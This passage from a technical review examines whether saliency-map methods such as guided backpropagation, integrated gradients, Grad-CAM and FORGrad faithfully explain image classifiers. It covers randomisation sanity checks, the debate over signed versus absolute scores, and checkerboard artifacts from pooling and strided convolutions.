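Keeping negative contributions makes the map less stable. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) added a perturbation with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to the input of VGG-16. The map from the basic LRP rule changed by 1.5 per cent, compared with 0.06 to 0.11 per cent for the other rules. They attribute the difference to jumps when ReLUs switch on or off, which affect the basic rule's map but not the z⁺ map. But a map can be stable because it depends on little of the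 network, so stability alone is not a reason to prefer the z⁺ rule.

### What guided maps may still show

Zeiler and Fergus designed DeconvNet to show what activates a feature inside the network, and they had direct evidence that it did. They covered parts of photographs with a grey square and recorded the response of a feature in the top convolution layer. The response dropped strongly when the square covered the structure shown in the DeconvNet picture.

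The same experiment shows why such a picture may not explain the predicted class. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature responded to text on the car, but the score for the correct class depended most on the wheel. The two can differ because the classifier combines many features.

Guided maps also contain some information about the trained network. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that a pixel can stand out only if it connects to the output through a path of active units with positive derivatives throughout. The map can therefore show which image patterns pass through the network.

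Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, argue that similar maps for different classes are not surprising, because an image classifier detects the same features whatever the class and only the last layer combines them into separate class scores. This is a better defence of using the maps to show detected features than of using them to explain a class, since the last layer's weights determine which features count for that class. The raw-gradient maps of VGG-16 did change with the class.

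Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, develop the defence by extending the image-recovery result to RectGrad and the z⁺ rule, and from Gaussian weights to any random weights that favour no direction. In their view, these maps show the input information the network uses, and people should not read them as scores for individual pixels.

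They also showed that some changes to the later layers do affect the maps. Replacing weights with random ones left the picture largely intact, but setting most of them to zero removed much of it. In one fully connected layer, for instance, they kept only 0.25 per cent of the input units. The map evidently depends on whether enough signal can get back through a layer, though little on what the layer has learned.

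In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues fed guided maps of CIFAR-10 images back into the network as inputs. The network's original prediction was more likely to be correct when the map and the image produced similar evidence for the predicted class. This suggests a link between the maps and the network's decisions. However, as with Liu and JaJa's recognition score, a map that partly copies the photograph could do well on this test without showing what the network had used.

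Their theory also gives a reason for caution with deletion tests, in which guided maps can do well. High-scoring pixels in these maps tend to activate many units. Removing them disrupts the network's processing in general, so the prediction may change even if the map contains little information about the class.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that the lack of class information may be harmless in brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local, low-level features can be enough to predict the disease and there is little conflicting evidence. It matters much more when explaining why a network answered "cat" for a photograph of a cat and a dog.

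### Controls for a modified backward pass

To check a conclusion drawn from guided maps, researchers have to rerun the backward pass with the ordinary ReLU rule, not just remove the clipping or rescaling. They can also compute the map for a different class. If the map hardly changes, it can't support a claim about why the network chose the original class.

Comparing saliency maps between models requires the same examples as well as the same backward rule. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026) compares two heartbeat classifiers, one using colour-coded recordings and the other monochrome ones. For the colour model, guided maps had a median faithfulness score of 0.698 on at-risk beats that the model detected and −0.092 on those it missed. In one round of recordings, the colour model detected 85 of 125 at-risk beats and the monochrome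 model only 23, so the colour model's maps seemed more faithful. On the 20 beats that both models classified correctly, the colour model's maps no longer seemed more faithful, although they were still more stable and better localised for six of the seven methods.

A guided map can be sharper than the raw gradient but less faithful to the model, so sharpness is no reason to trust it when the two disagree. In the random network of Nie and colleagues, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable image of a cat although the network had never learned to recognise one. The raw gradient looked like noise, but it correctly showed how each pixel affected the output.

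## Saliency maps of randomised networks and the dispute over sign

If a method draws the same map for a trained network and for one with random weights, the map can't explain anything the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al.) turned this comparison into a general test, which researchers still apply to new methods. Researchers disputed its first results because some verdicts changed when the scores kept their signs instead of being converted to absolute values.

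### Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

The test covered raw gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and several methods that combine a gradient with something else. The simplest of these is gradient times input, which multiplies each pixel's derivative by its value:

e_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

Integrated gradients uses the average derivative on the line from a baseline x′ to the image instead:

e_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

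Integrated gradients scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline, a property known as completeness. For example, f(x) = x₁x₂ equals 6 at the point (2, 3). The gradient there is (3, 2), so gradient times input gives (6, 6), which adds up to 12. Along the line from the baseline (0, 0) to (2, 3), the derivatives grow steadily from zero to 3 and 2, so their averages are 1.5 and 1. Integrated gradients multiplies these averages by the inputs and gives (3, 3), which adds up to 6.

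Like gradient times input, integrated gradients gives some pixels a score of zero whatever the network computes. In integrated gradients, these are the pixels that have the same value in the image and the baseline, so a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero.

Grad-CAM works with the last convolution layer instead of the pixels. That layer outputs several grids of numbers, called feature maps. Grad-CAM averages the derivative of the class's logit over each feature map A^k, uses the average α_k as a weight, adds up the weighted maps and removes negative totals:

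ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

For example, suppose two feature maps, each with four positions, are (3, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 0, 1), with weights of 1 and −0.5. The weighted sum is (3, −1, 0, 0.5), and replacing the negative value with zero gives (3, 0, 0, 0.5). Software then enlarges this coarse grid to the size of the image. Guided Grad-CAM adds fine detail by multiplying the enlarged grid by a guided backpropagation map.

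### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues used two tests. In the first, they replaced the weights with random numbers layer by layer, from the last to the first, until all the weights were random, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They also tried randomising one layer at a time and leaving the others as they were.

The experiments on photographs used Inception v3, trained on ImageNet and randomised in 17 stages. Other experiments used a convolutional network and a fully connected one, each trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes. The random weights came from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

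In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it reproduced more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network can only memorise the labels, so its accuracy on new images is no better than guessing. A map that looks the same for this network and for one trained on the correct labels doesn't depend on the relation between images and labels.

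They measured similarity in four ways:

- Spearman's rank correlation of the absolute values
- Spearman's rank correlation with signs kept
- structural similarity
- the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients, which summarise the directions of the edges in each part of a picture

They used the last two measures only for ImageNet photographs. To find out how unrelated maps would score, they compared the raw-gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise. All four averages were within 0.002 of zero.

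Raw-gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomised. Maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM did not change when only the higher layers were randomised. Maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients still showed a visible outline of the input after randomisation. Some methods also gave similar maps for a network trained on the true labels and one trained on shuffled labels.

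An early version of Adebayo and colleagues' paper overstated the result for guided backpropagation, describing the method as completely invariant to the weights. Sixt and colleagues got different maps and confirmed that a bug in the original code had left the maps identical even after the early layers were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues then published a correction, which reported that random weights in the lower layers do distort the map, although the map of a fully random network still closely resembles the input. The main conclusion still holds, because the maps do not depend on the weights in the higher layers. But the bug may have affected one of the paper's most striking pictures, which shows almost indistinguishable guided maps of a bone X-ray from a trained network and a random one.

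### The comparison with edge detectors

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture. It uses no network or training data, so its output would stay the same in both tests. Adebayo and colleagues found that this output closely resembles some saliency maps. They also set everything in a photograph except its edges to zero and recomputed the maps. The guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps looked much like those of the full photograph. Someone who sees the outline of a dog in such a map may think the outline is why the network answered "dog".

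They explained part of the likeness with a very small network that slides a single 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up all the outputs. The derivative for a pixel is the sum of the filter weights at the positions where the ReLU is active. In an evenly coloured region, the same positions are active around every pixel, so the derivative is constant. Near an edge, the pattern of active positions changes, and so does the derivative.

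A single row of pixels is enough to see this. Suppose the filter computes twice the right-hand pixel minus the left-hand one, and the row has four pixels of brightness 1 followed by four of 0.2. Leaving out the two ends of the row, the derivatives are:

| Pixel | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Derivative | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

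The filter's output is negative only where the filter straddles the drop in brightness. The ReLU blocks the output there, so the edge appears in the map even though the filter was not trained to find edges. A step from dark to bright would not appear in the map with this filter.

These are raw gradients, so a raw-gradient control would not remove the outline. The raw gradient looked like noise in Nie and colleagues' random network because it mixed many filters with positive and negative weights. An untrained network with few filters can give a less noisy map.

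### Sundararajan and Taly's reply

The dispute began with a shorter workshop paper published before *Sanity Checks*. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* that random and trained networks produce visually and quantitatively similar explanations. On Inception v3, guided maps did not change. The rank correlation for raw gradients and integrated gradients fell at first but then stayed fairly steady, particularly in the middle of the network.

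They suggested that the maps mostly reflect low-level features such as edges, which a convolutional network picks up even with random weights. As support, they cited an experiment in which a simple classifier using only the features of an untrained network had an error rate of just 2 per cent on MNIST.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, defended integrated gradients, a method they had helped invent. Their reply covered only the MNIST results and traced the similarity to two choices in the analysis. The workshop paper had taken absolute values before computing the rank correlation, and it had included pixels that integrated gradients must score as zero because they match the baseline. The baseline was black, as are nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image.

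The two choices reinforce each other. For example, an image might have ten pixels, eight of them black and therefore scored zero. Map A gives the other two absolute scores of 3 and 1, while map B gives them 1 and 3. The maps disagree about which of the two matters more, but their rank correlation is 0.975 because both rank those two pixels above the eight zeros. When signs are kept, the zeros usually fall between the negative and positive scores and affect the correlation much less.

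For large maps whose non-zero scores are unrelated, the expected correlation of the absolute values is

3z / (3z + (1 − z)²),

where z is the share of pixels that are zero in both maps. The formula gives 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80 per cent are. Sundararajan and Taly found the same pattern by simulation: with half the entries at zero, two random vectors already had a correlation above 0.8.

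They then recomputed the correlations on 50 MNIST images, randomising a convolutional network from the top down.

| Integrated gradients, trained against random network | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | Nearly 1.0 |
| Absolute values, pixels that are not black | About 0.4 |
| Signs kept, all pixels | 0 |

The second figure drops sharply once the output layer is random and then levels off at 0.4. Sundararajan and Taly attribute the remaining similarity to the multiplication by the input, because with random weights a pixel's score is in effect its brightness times a random number. They multiplied images by pairs of random vectors and got an average correlation of 0.424 (99 per cent interval 0.413 to 0.437), which is close to the similarity that remained.

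Brightness creates this correlation when the signs are discarded. If one pixel is ten times as bright as another, and each is multiplied by its own random number from a normal distribution with mean zero, the brighter pixel has the larger absolute score about 94 per cent of the time. Two maps made with independent random numbers therefore rank the pixels in the same order about 88 per cent of the time. If the signs are kept, either pixel is equally likely to rank first, so the maps agree only half the time.

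In signed maps of a handwritten 8, parts of the digit flipped from positive to negative as the network became random. Taking absolute values hides these flips. Rescaling each map also hides a change in the total of the scores. Integrated gradients scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline, and this total shrank towards zero as the weights became random.

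Both sides were right about the maps they measured. The signed scores of integrated gradients clearly depend on the weights, but much of what a reader recognises in an unsigned map comes from the input. Smilkov and colleagues had found unsigned maps clearer for ImageNet photographs. Sundararajan and Taly argued only that the workshop paper had not shown integrated gradients to be untrustworthy, and they agreed that the display of such maps needs more work.

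Adebayo and colleagues wrote *Sanity Checks* partly as a response. It reports rank correlations and shows maps both with and without absolute values, so readers can check whether a result depends on taking absolute values. They also narrowed the workshop paper's claim about local explanations in general, stating in the final paper that *some* methods are independent of the model and the training data.

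### Removing the multiplication

Given the figure of 0.424, a direct check is to compute integrated gradients without the factor x − x′. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) did this on an Inception network in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*. From the third stage of randomisation onwards, the maps without the factor looked random, while those with it still showed the object. Structural similarity to the original map was almost half as high without the factor as with it.

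But the signed rank correlation was close to zero for both versions as soon as the last layer was randomised. Integrated gradients would therefore seem to keep much of its map if a researcher reported only structural similarity, and none of it if they reported only signed rank correlation.

In the MNIST test with shuffled labels, maps with the input multiplier still showed the digit, while maps without it looked random. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing both versions to see how much structure comes from the input. This comparison shows the effect of the multiplication, just as a raw-gradient control shows the effect of clipping, although the version without the multiplier is still an average of many gradients.

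They also tested a version of the language model BERT trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Once its weights were randomised, even the maps with the factor were dissimilar to the originals, with a median cosine similarity near zero. They concluded that saliency maps are more sensitive to random weights for text than for images.

One reason is that BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues added up the scores for those numbers to get one score per word, so positive and negative scores could cancel. Unlike a photograph, these lists also have no outlines that could carry over into the map. But the researchers used structural similarity for images and cosine similarity for text. The signed rank correlation, which they computed for both, ended near zero each time, so much of the contrast between text and images may come from the choice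 of measure.

### Does the result depend on the task?

A map can also stay the same after randomisation because the trained and random networks happen to respond to the same thing. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) points out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. If a random network responds to the digit at all, its map may look like the correct map of a trained network, and this similarity is not evidence against the saliency method. Most ImageNet photographs also show one centred object.

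In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder, because it determines both the trained model and the images on which researchers test it. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average the effect of training over several tasks:

Λ(x) = Σ_t [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] · P(t | x)

S is the saliency map of image x, M_t is a model trained on task t, M′ is a random model, and P(t | x) is the probability that the image came from task t. The original test is the special case with only the usual tasks.

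They then built tasks in which the correct map had to differ from that of a random network. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to MNIST digits, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. In another, they placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. The raw gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network.

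Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test gives no reason to prefer the raw gradient to guided backpropagation. Their evidence is example pictures without similarity scores, and they compared trained networks with completely random ones rather than randomising only the top layers. Their results are consistent with the finding that guided maps don't depend on the higher layers, because the maps depend on the lower layers, which training on a new task can change. The results also show that a guided map can highlight the right object when the lower layers have learned to filter out the wrong one.

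### Noise scores well and faithful maps may barely change

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the randomisation test and another kind of evaluation produce different rankings of saliency methods. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the highest-scoring regions with blurred patches and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better than the raw gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation had done worse than all three in the randomisation test.

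They give two explanations. The first concerns noise. Structural similarity contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of maps A and B in a small window, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. For unrelated noise the covariance is zero. If both maps have a standard deviation of 0.2 and C is 0.0009, the factor is about 0.01. A program that ignored the network and printed fresh noise each time would therefore get a nearly perfect score.

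Raw gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain their good result on the randomisation test. The test can't distinguish a map that changes because it reflects the weights from one that changes because it is erratic.

Binder and colleagues' second explanation is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the later layers can't respond to it either, whatever their weights. So a faithful map must give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomisation. In their examples, the surface of a lake and a patch of grass stayed irrelevant throughout.

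Regions that dominated before randomisation will also usually dominate afterwards. Suppose a layer outputs two groups with the same number of values, every value in the first group is at least five times as large as any in the second, and random weights then multiply them all. According to a theorem of Binder and colleagues, if the first group's weighted total is positive, the probability that the second group's total matches or exceeds it is at most about 6 per cent.

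Skip connections in a ResNet preserve even more of the original output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits remained strongly correlated with the original ones, and the explanations barely changed. Because the network had changed only a little, a completely different map would have misrepresented it.

They accept that an explanation should depend on the weights. They object to ranking methods by how much the map changes, and recommend using the test only to decide whether there is any effect. They also acknowledge a weakness in the evaluation they set against the test, since replacing parts of a photograph produces images unlike those the network was trained on. The theory of Zheng and colleagues is another reason for caution about the good results of guided maps in that evaluation.

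### Two revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test with two new versions, neither of which randomises from the top down. The smooth version randomises from the first layer upwards and, as SmoothGrad does, averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before the comparison. Gradient-based methods lost most from this change, which fits the argument about noise. But the largest gap in structural similarity between methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. By this measure, noise accounts for only a small part of the differences.

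The efficient version compares only the original network with a fully random one, and it doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of a map into bins and calculates the entropy of the resulting histogram:

ξ = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

Here p_i is the share of pixels in bin i. Entropy is low when most pixels have similar scores and high when the scores spread evenly over the bins. The test measures the relative rise in entropy after randomisation. If a map has 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent of its pixels in four bins and the map from a random network has 25 per cent in each, entropy rises from 0.94 to 1.39, or by 47 per cent.

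This removes structural similarity's bias towards noise, but a histogram doesn't record where the pixels are. If randomisation moved all the bright pixels from a dog to the background and left their number the same, the efficient test would detect no change.

The ranking of methods differed considerably between the original and the efficient test, and guided backpropagation moved above the raw gradient and SmoothGrad in the efficient one. As a check, Hedström and colleagues included random scores as if they were an explanation method. These ranked lower in the efficient test, as they should, but in some settings they still ranked above Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad.

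Hedström and colleagues also evaluated the tests themselves, measuring whether each gave stable results under small disturbances and different results under large ones. The smooth and efficient versions each scored higher than the original in 12 of 16 settings. All the scores were between 0.52 and 0.74, where 1 is ideal, and many of the differences were within the variation between repeats. The explanations from every method changed to some degree when the weights were randomised, so every method passes a test that only checks whether explanations depend on the weights.

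### What passing proves

A map that passes the randomisation test is sensitive to the network's weights, as any faithful map must be, but it may still be unfaithful. For example, a program might compute the raw gradient correctly but then, through a bug, move every score to a different pixel, using the same rearrangement for every map. Rearranging two maps in the same way leaves their rank correlation unchanged, so the faulty program would do exactly as well as the raw gradient on a test that measures similarity by rank correlation, even though its maps point to the wrong pixels.

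A poor score is also ambiguous. The method may ignore the weights, as guided backpropagation ignores those of the higher layers, or the score may result from absolute values, pixels that are zero by construction, an image with only one object, or a network that randomisation has barely changed.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still often treat the randomisation test as evidence of more than sensitivity. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists it among measures of fidelity, its term for how well an explanation reflects the model. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) concludes from low correlations after randomisation that its maps highlight what the model sees, a claim about faithfulness.

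That study reports the absolute value of the rank correlation. Similarly, *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten randomly chosen layers and scores the change as one minus the absolute correlation. Taking the absolute value of the correlation is different from taking absolute values of the map, but it also hides signs, so a map whose scores all switched sign would count as unchanged. There can be a reason for this choice. Sixt and colleagues found that randomising the last layer sometimes only reversed the sign of maps from the z⁺ rule, so they also compared inverted maps to avoid mistaking a reversal for sensitivity.

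The choice of similarity measure alone can determine the outcome. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) uses several measures to compare maps of 28 images before and after fully randomising the network. One is the overlap between the top 10 per cent of positions, which would be about 0.10 for unrelated maps. The table gives three of the study's six methods. RISE scores regions by covering random parts of the image, and the third row is the study's own method.

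| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |
| qZACH | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |

The RISE maps hardly changed by cosine similarity, but they have almost nothing in common with the originals by the other two measures. The measures disagree in this way when all the scores in a map are positive and nearly equal. For example, the lists (100, 101, 102) and (102, 101, 100) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999 and a rank correlation of −1. Integrated gradients, which the study describes as the most clearly sensitive method, has the lowest cosine similarity. However, its overlap is more than twice the chance level, so some of the highest-scoring positions survived randomisation.

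*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which applies integrated gradients to a weather model, makes a better-designed comparison. It randomises the weights with five seeds and compares the random models' maps with one another and with the trained model's maps. The trained model's maps were always less similar to the random ones than the random ones were to each other, so the difference isn't just ordinary variation between sets of weights. The study also compares every map with the input to check for the effect that Sundararajan and Taly described. The spatial patterns of the maps had almost no similarity to those of the input.

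Other studies combine the test with checks of a different property. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, pairs the efficient test with a comparison of the maps for two different classes. The comparison would expose a method that depends on the weights but gives the same map whatever class it is supposed to explain.

*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) explains classifications of birds and aircraft by scoring parts of the object and pairs of parts. When the researchers replaced the learned description of each class with random numbers, accuracy on birds fell from 92 to 1.5 per cent and the rank correlation of the scores fell from 1 to 0. They also checked that the scores add up to the class's logit, and the largest error over 5,794 bird photographs was 0.000015. Adding up to the logit is a stricter requirement than sensitivity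 to the weights, but many other ways of dividing the same logit among the parts would meet it just as exactly.

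## Checkerboard patterns from pooling and strided convolution

The raw gradient did comparatively well in the randomisation tests because it changes when the weights do. But it also depends on how a network's layers are arranged, which those tests don't change. Layers that shrink an image can add a regular grid or fine speckle to the gradient, even if nobody has clipped, smoothed or rescaled it.

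### A grid from a uniform image

A convolution with a stride of 2 moves its kernel two pixels at a time, which halves the width and height of the image. In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) apply such a convolution, with kernel weights (1, 1) in the top row and (1, −1) in the bottom row, to a 16 × 16 image in which every pixel is 1. They then sum the outputs and differentiate the sum with respect to each pixel.

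The kernel is two pixels wide and moves with a stride of 2, so its positions don't overlap. Each pixel is multiplied by only one weight, and that weight is the pixel's derivative. The gradient therefore repeats a block of three +1s and one −1 across the image, even though the image is uniform. Any photograph would give the same grid because the function is linear. With a stride of 1, every pixel away from the border would be multiplied by each of the four weights in turn, so its derivative would be 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2 and the grid would disappear.

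Kernels larger than the stride can overlap unevenly. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) traced visible checkerboards in computer-generated images to this overlap in deconvolution layers, and pointed out that the backward pass of a convolution performs the same operation as those layers. With a 3 × 3 kernel and a stride of 2, a pixel can fall under one, two or four kernel positions. If all the weights are equal, the derivatives for some pixels are four times as large as those for nearby pixels.

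An extreme case is a 1 × 1 convolution with a stride of 2, which ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 both contain. As *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) explains, this layer uses only a quarter of its input positions, so the other three quarters get no gradient from it.

Pooling layers also shrink the grid. Suppose a pooling window contains the values (3, 1, 0, 2) and a gradient of 4 arrives from the layer above.

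| Backward rule | Gradient passed down |
|---|---|
| Max-pooling | (4, 0, 0, 0) |
| Average-pooling | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Max-pooling with proportional sharing | (2, 0, 0, 0) plus shares for the rest: (2, 0.67, 0, 1.33) in total |

The last row uses the smoothing rule from *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019), which gives each position a share of the gradient proportional to its value. Only the first two rows are derivatives, and they are derivatives of different networks because average-pooling also changes the forward pass.

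Max-pooling produces a less regular pattern than a stride does, because the position of the largest value depends on the photograph. Odena and colleagues saw both patterns in gradients. They attributed the checkerboards to strides and the less organised speckle to max-pooling.

### Measuring fine detail layer by layer

*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2024) measured these patterns with the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Broad shapes need only low frequencies, while a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next has the highest frequency a pixel grid can hold. The study averaged wave strength over all directions and over 1,000 images, then fitted a straight line to strength against frequency. The less steeply this line falls, the more fine detail there is.

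Maps from gradient-based methods contained more high-frequency detail than maps from perturbation-based methods, which alter parts of the image and record the change in output. Maps from Grad-CAM and similar methods fell in between. This comparison alone doesn't show that the gradient's fine detail is noise, because perturbation methods usually alter whole regions and so can't produce much of it.

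Muzellec and colleagues followed the gradient backwards from the output of ResNet-50 and found a jump in high frequencies at each max-pooling layer between blocks. The other layers within a block made little difference. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar trend, so training can't be the main cause.

Putting average-pooling into ResNet-50 markedly reduced the high frequencies, but the strided convolutions were replaced as well, so this experiment can't separate the effect of max-pooling from that of strides. VGG-16 is a cleaner comparison because it shrinks the image only by pooling, and average-pooling reduced the high frequencies there too. Max-pooling also added less fine detail with a stride of 1 than with a stride of 2, while a stride of 4 was no worse than 2. Skipping positions and choosing the largest value therefore both contribute to the pattern.

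Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, give another reason for noisy gradients, which applies even without pooling. Differentiation amplifies rapid variation. For example, sin(x) + 0.1 sin(20x) has a ripple a tenth as high as its main wave, but in its derivative, cos(x) + 2 cos(20x), the ripple is twice as high as the main wave. This explanation is compatible with that of Muzellec and colleagues, but the frequencies here describe how the output varies as one pixel's value changes, whereas Muzellec and colleagues measured patterns across the image.

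### How FORGrad filters the gradient

FORGrad, Muzellec and colleagues' remedy, takes the Fourier transform of the gradient, removes the frequencies above a cut-off, and transforms the result back. Any other steps, such as multiplying by the input, come after this filtering.

In the 2 × 2 example, the repeating block is the sum of a constant 0.5 and three alternating patterns of height 0.5. One pattern alternates across columns, one across rows, and one in a checkerboard. A filter that removes all three leaves 0.5 everywhere.

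Muzellec and colleagues choose the cut-off by its effect on insertion and deletion scores, which Bansal and colleagues also used. Each score is the class probability averaged over the insertion or deletion steps, so a good map has a high insertion score and a low deletion score. If four deletions leave probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the deletion score is 0.2. If four insertions give 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the insertion score is 0.7. They call the difference between the two scores, here 0.5, faithfulness.

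For each combination of network and method, they tried a range of cut-offs on 1,280 ImageNet images and kept the one that gave the highest average difference. They then tested that cut-off on 1,280 other images.

| Insertion minus deletion, before → after filtering | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.16 → 0.16 |
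| Integrated gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| RISE (perturbation-based, unfiltered) | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

On ResNet-50, filtering brought SmoothGrad close to RISE. The filtered gradient took 0.89 seconds for 100 images, compared with 626 seconds for RISE. Filtering made integrated gradients worse on ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network. The options for the cut-off included no filtering, so the cut-off that did best on the first set of images was evidently not the best on the second.

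Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, found smaller gains, from 0.294 to 0.308 for the gradient and from 0.374 to 0.407 for integrated gradients. They label these results ResNet-50, but the unfiltered scores match their averages over four networks, so it is unclear how directly the results compare with the first column.

### Does the score favour smooth maps?

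Testing on new images guards against a cut-off that suits only particular photographs, but the cut-off could still do well because it suits the scoring method. Muzellec and colleagues therefore scored random maps, some with a single smooth blob and others with the blob's pixels scattered over the image.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
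| Gradient | 0.127 | 0.316 | 0.189 |
| Random blob | 0.205 | 0.187 | −0.018 |
| Scattered pixels | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.041 |

The random blobs did worst overall, so smoothness alone isn't enough for a high score. However, the blobs were placed at random, while a filtered gradient usually forms a patch on the object. A blob in the centre of every image would be a stricter control, because most ImageNet objects are near the centre.

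In the deletion column, scattered pixels also scored almost as well as the gradient. Removing pixels all over an image disrupts the network whether or not those pixels were important, so speckled maps have an advantage on this metric.

The scores also depend on the choice of replacement pixels. When Muzellec and colleagues used random noise instead of a constant value, filtering still raised the gradient's score from 0.17 to 0.28, but only because insertion improved, while deletion became slightly worse. The gain from filtering shrank from 0.14 to 0.03 for SmoothGrad and from 0.07 to 0.01 for integrated gradients. Møller and colleagues also found that scores changed with the replacement, although the ranking of the three methods they compared stayed the same.

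Filtering brought almost no gain on μFidelity, a score that was not used to choose the cut-off. μFidelity is computed by removing random sets of pixels and correlating the drop in output with the sets' importance in the map. For the ResNet-50 gradient, it went from 0.40 to 0.39. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to the score's bias towards fine detail, since random scattered maps scored 0.31 and random blobs only 0.14. A closely related score also did not distinguish between 11 methods across eight networks in the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues.

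The best cut-off for μFidelity often differed from the best one for insertion and deletion. The cut-off therefore improves a chosen score but doesn't mark a natural boundary between signal and noise.

Smoothing the finished map instead of the gradient gave some of the same benefit. The plain gradient scored 0.28 either way, while SmoothGrad scored 0.32 with a filtered map and 0.37 with filtered gradients. As with averaging over noisy copies, the result can depend on whether smoothing comes before or after taking absolute values.

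### Do filtered gradients still predict small changes?

Muzellec and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't depend on these scores. They changed an image x by a small amount d and measured how well a filtered gradient ∇_σ f predicted the new output:

error = |f(x + d) − f(x) − d·∇_σ f(x)|

They divided this by the error of the unfiltered gradient. As controls, they used a gradient of zeros, a gradient with shuffled values, and random noise. Even strongly filtered gradients gave errors close to that of the unfiltered gradient and smaller than those of any control. On ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, the errors for zeros and shuffled values were about ten times those of the most strongly filtered gradient. Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the high frequencies are uninformative and can be considered noise.

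The controls show that the filtered gradient keeps useful information about both the size and the position of effects. But whether it loses anything important depends on the changes tested, and Muzellec and colleagues don't say which directions they used. The 2 × 2 example shows why this matters:

| Pixels brightened by 0.1 | True change in output | Raw gradient | Filtered gradient | Zero gradient |
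|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Only the pixel with weight −1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.05 | 0 |

The filtered gradient predicts the effect of the smooth change exactly. For the single-pixel change, it predicts the wrong direction and is less accurate than a gradient of zeros. A test that changed each pixel independently would detect this error, but a test with smooth changes would not.

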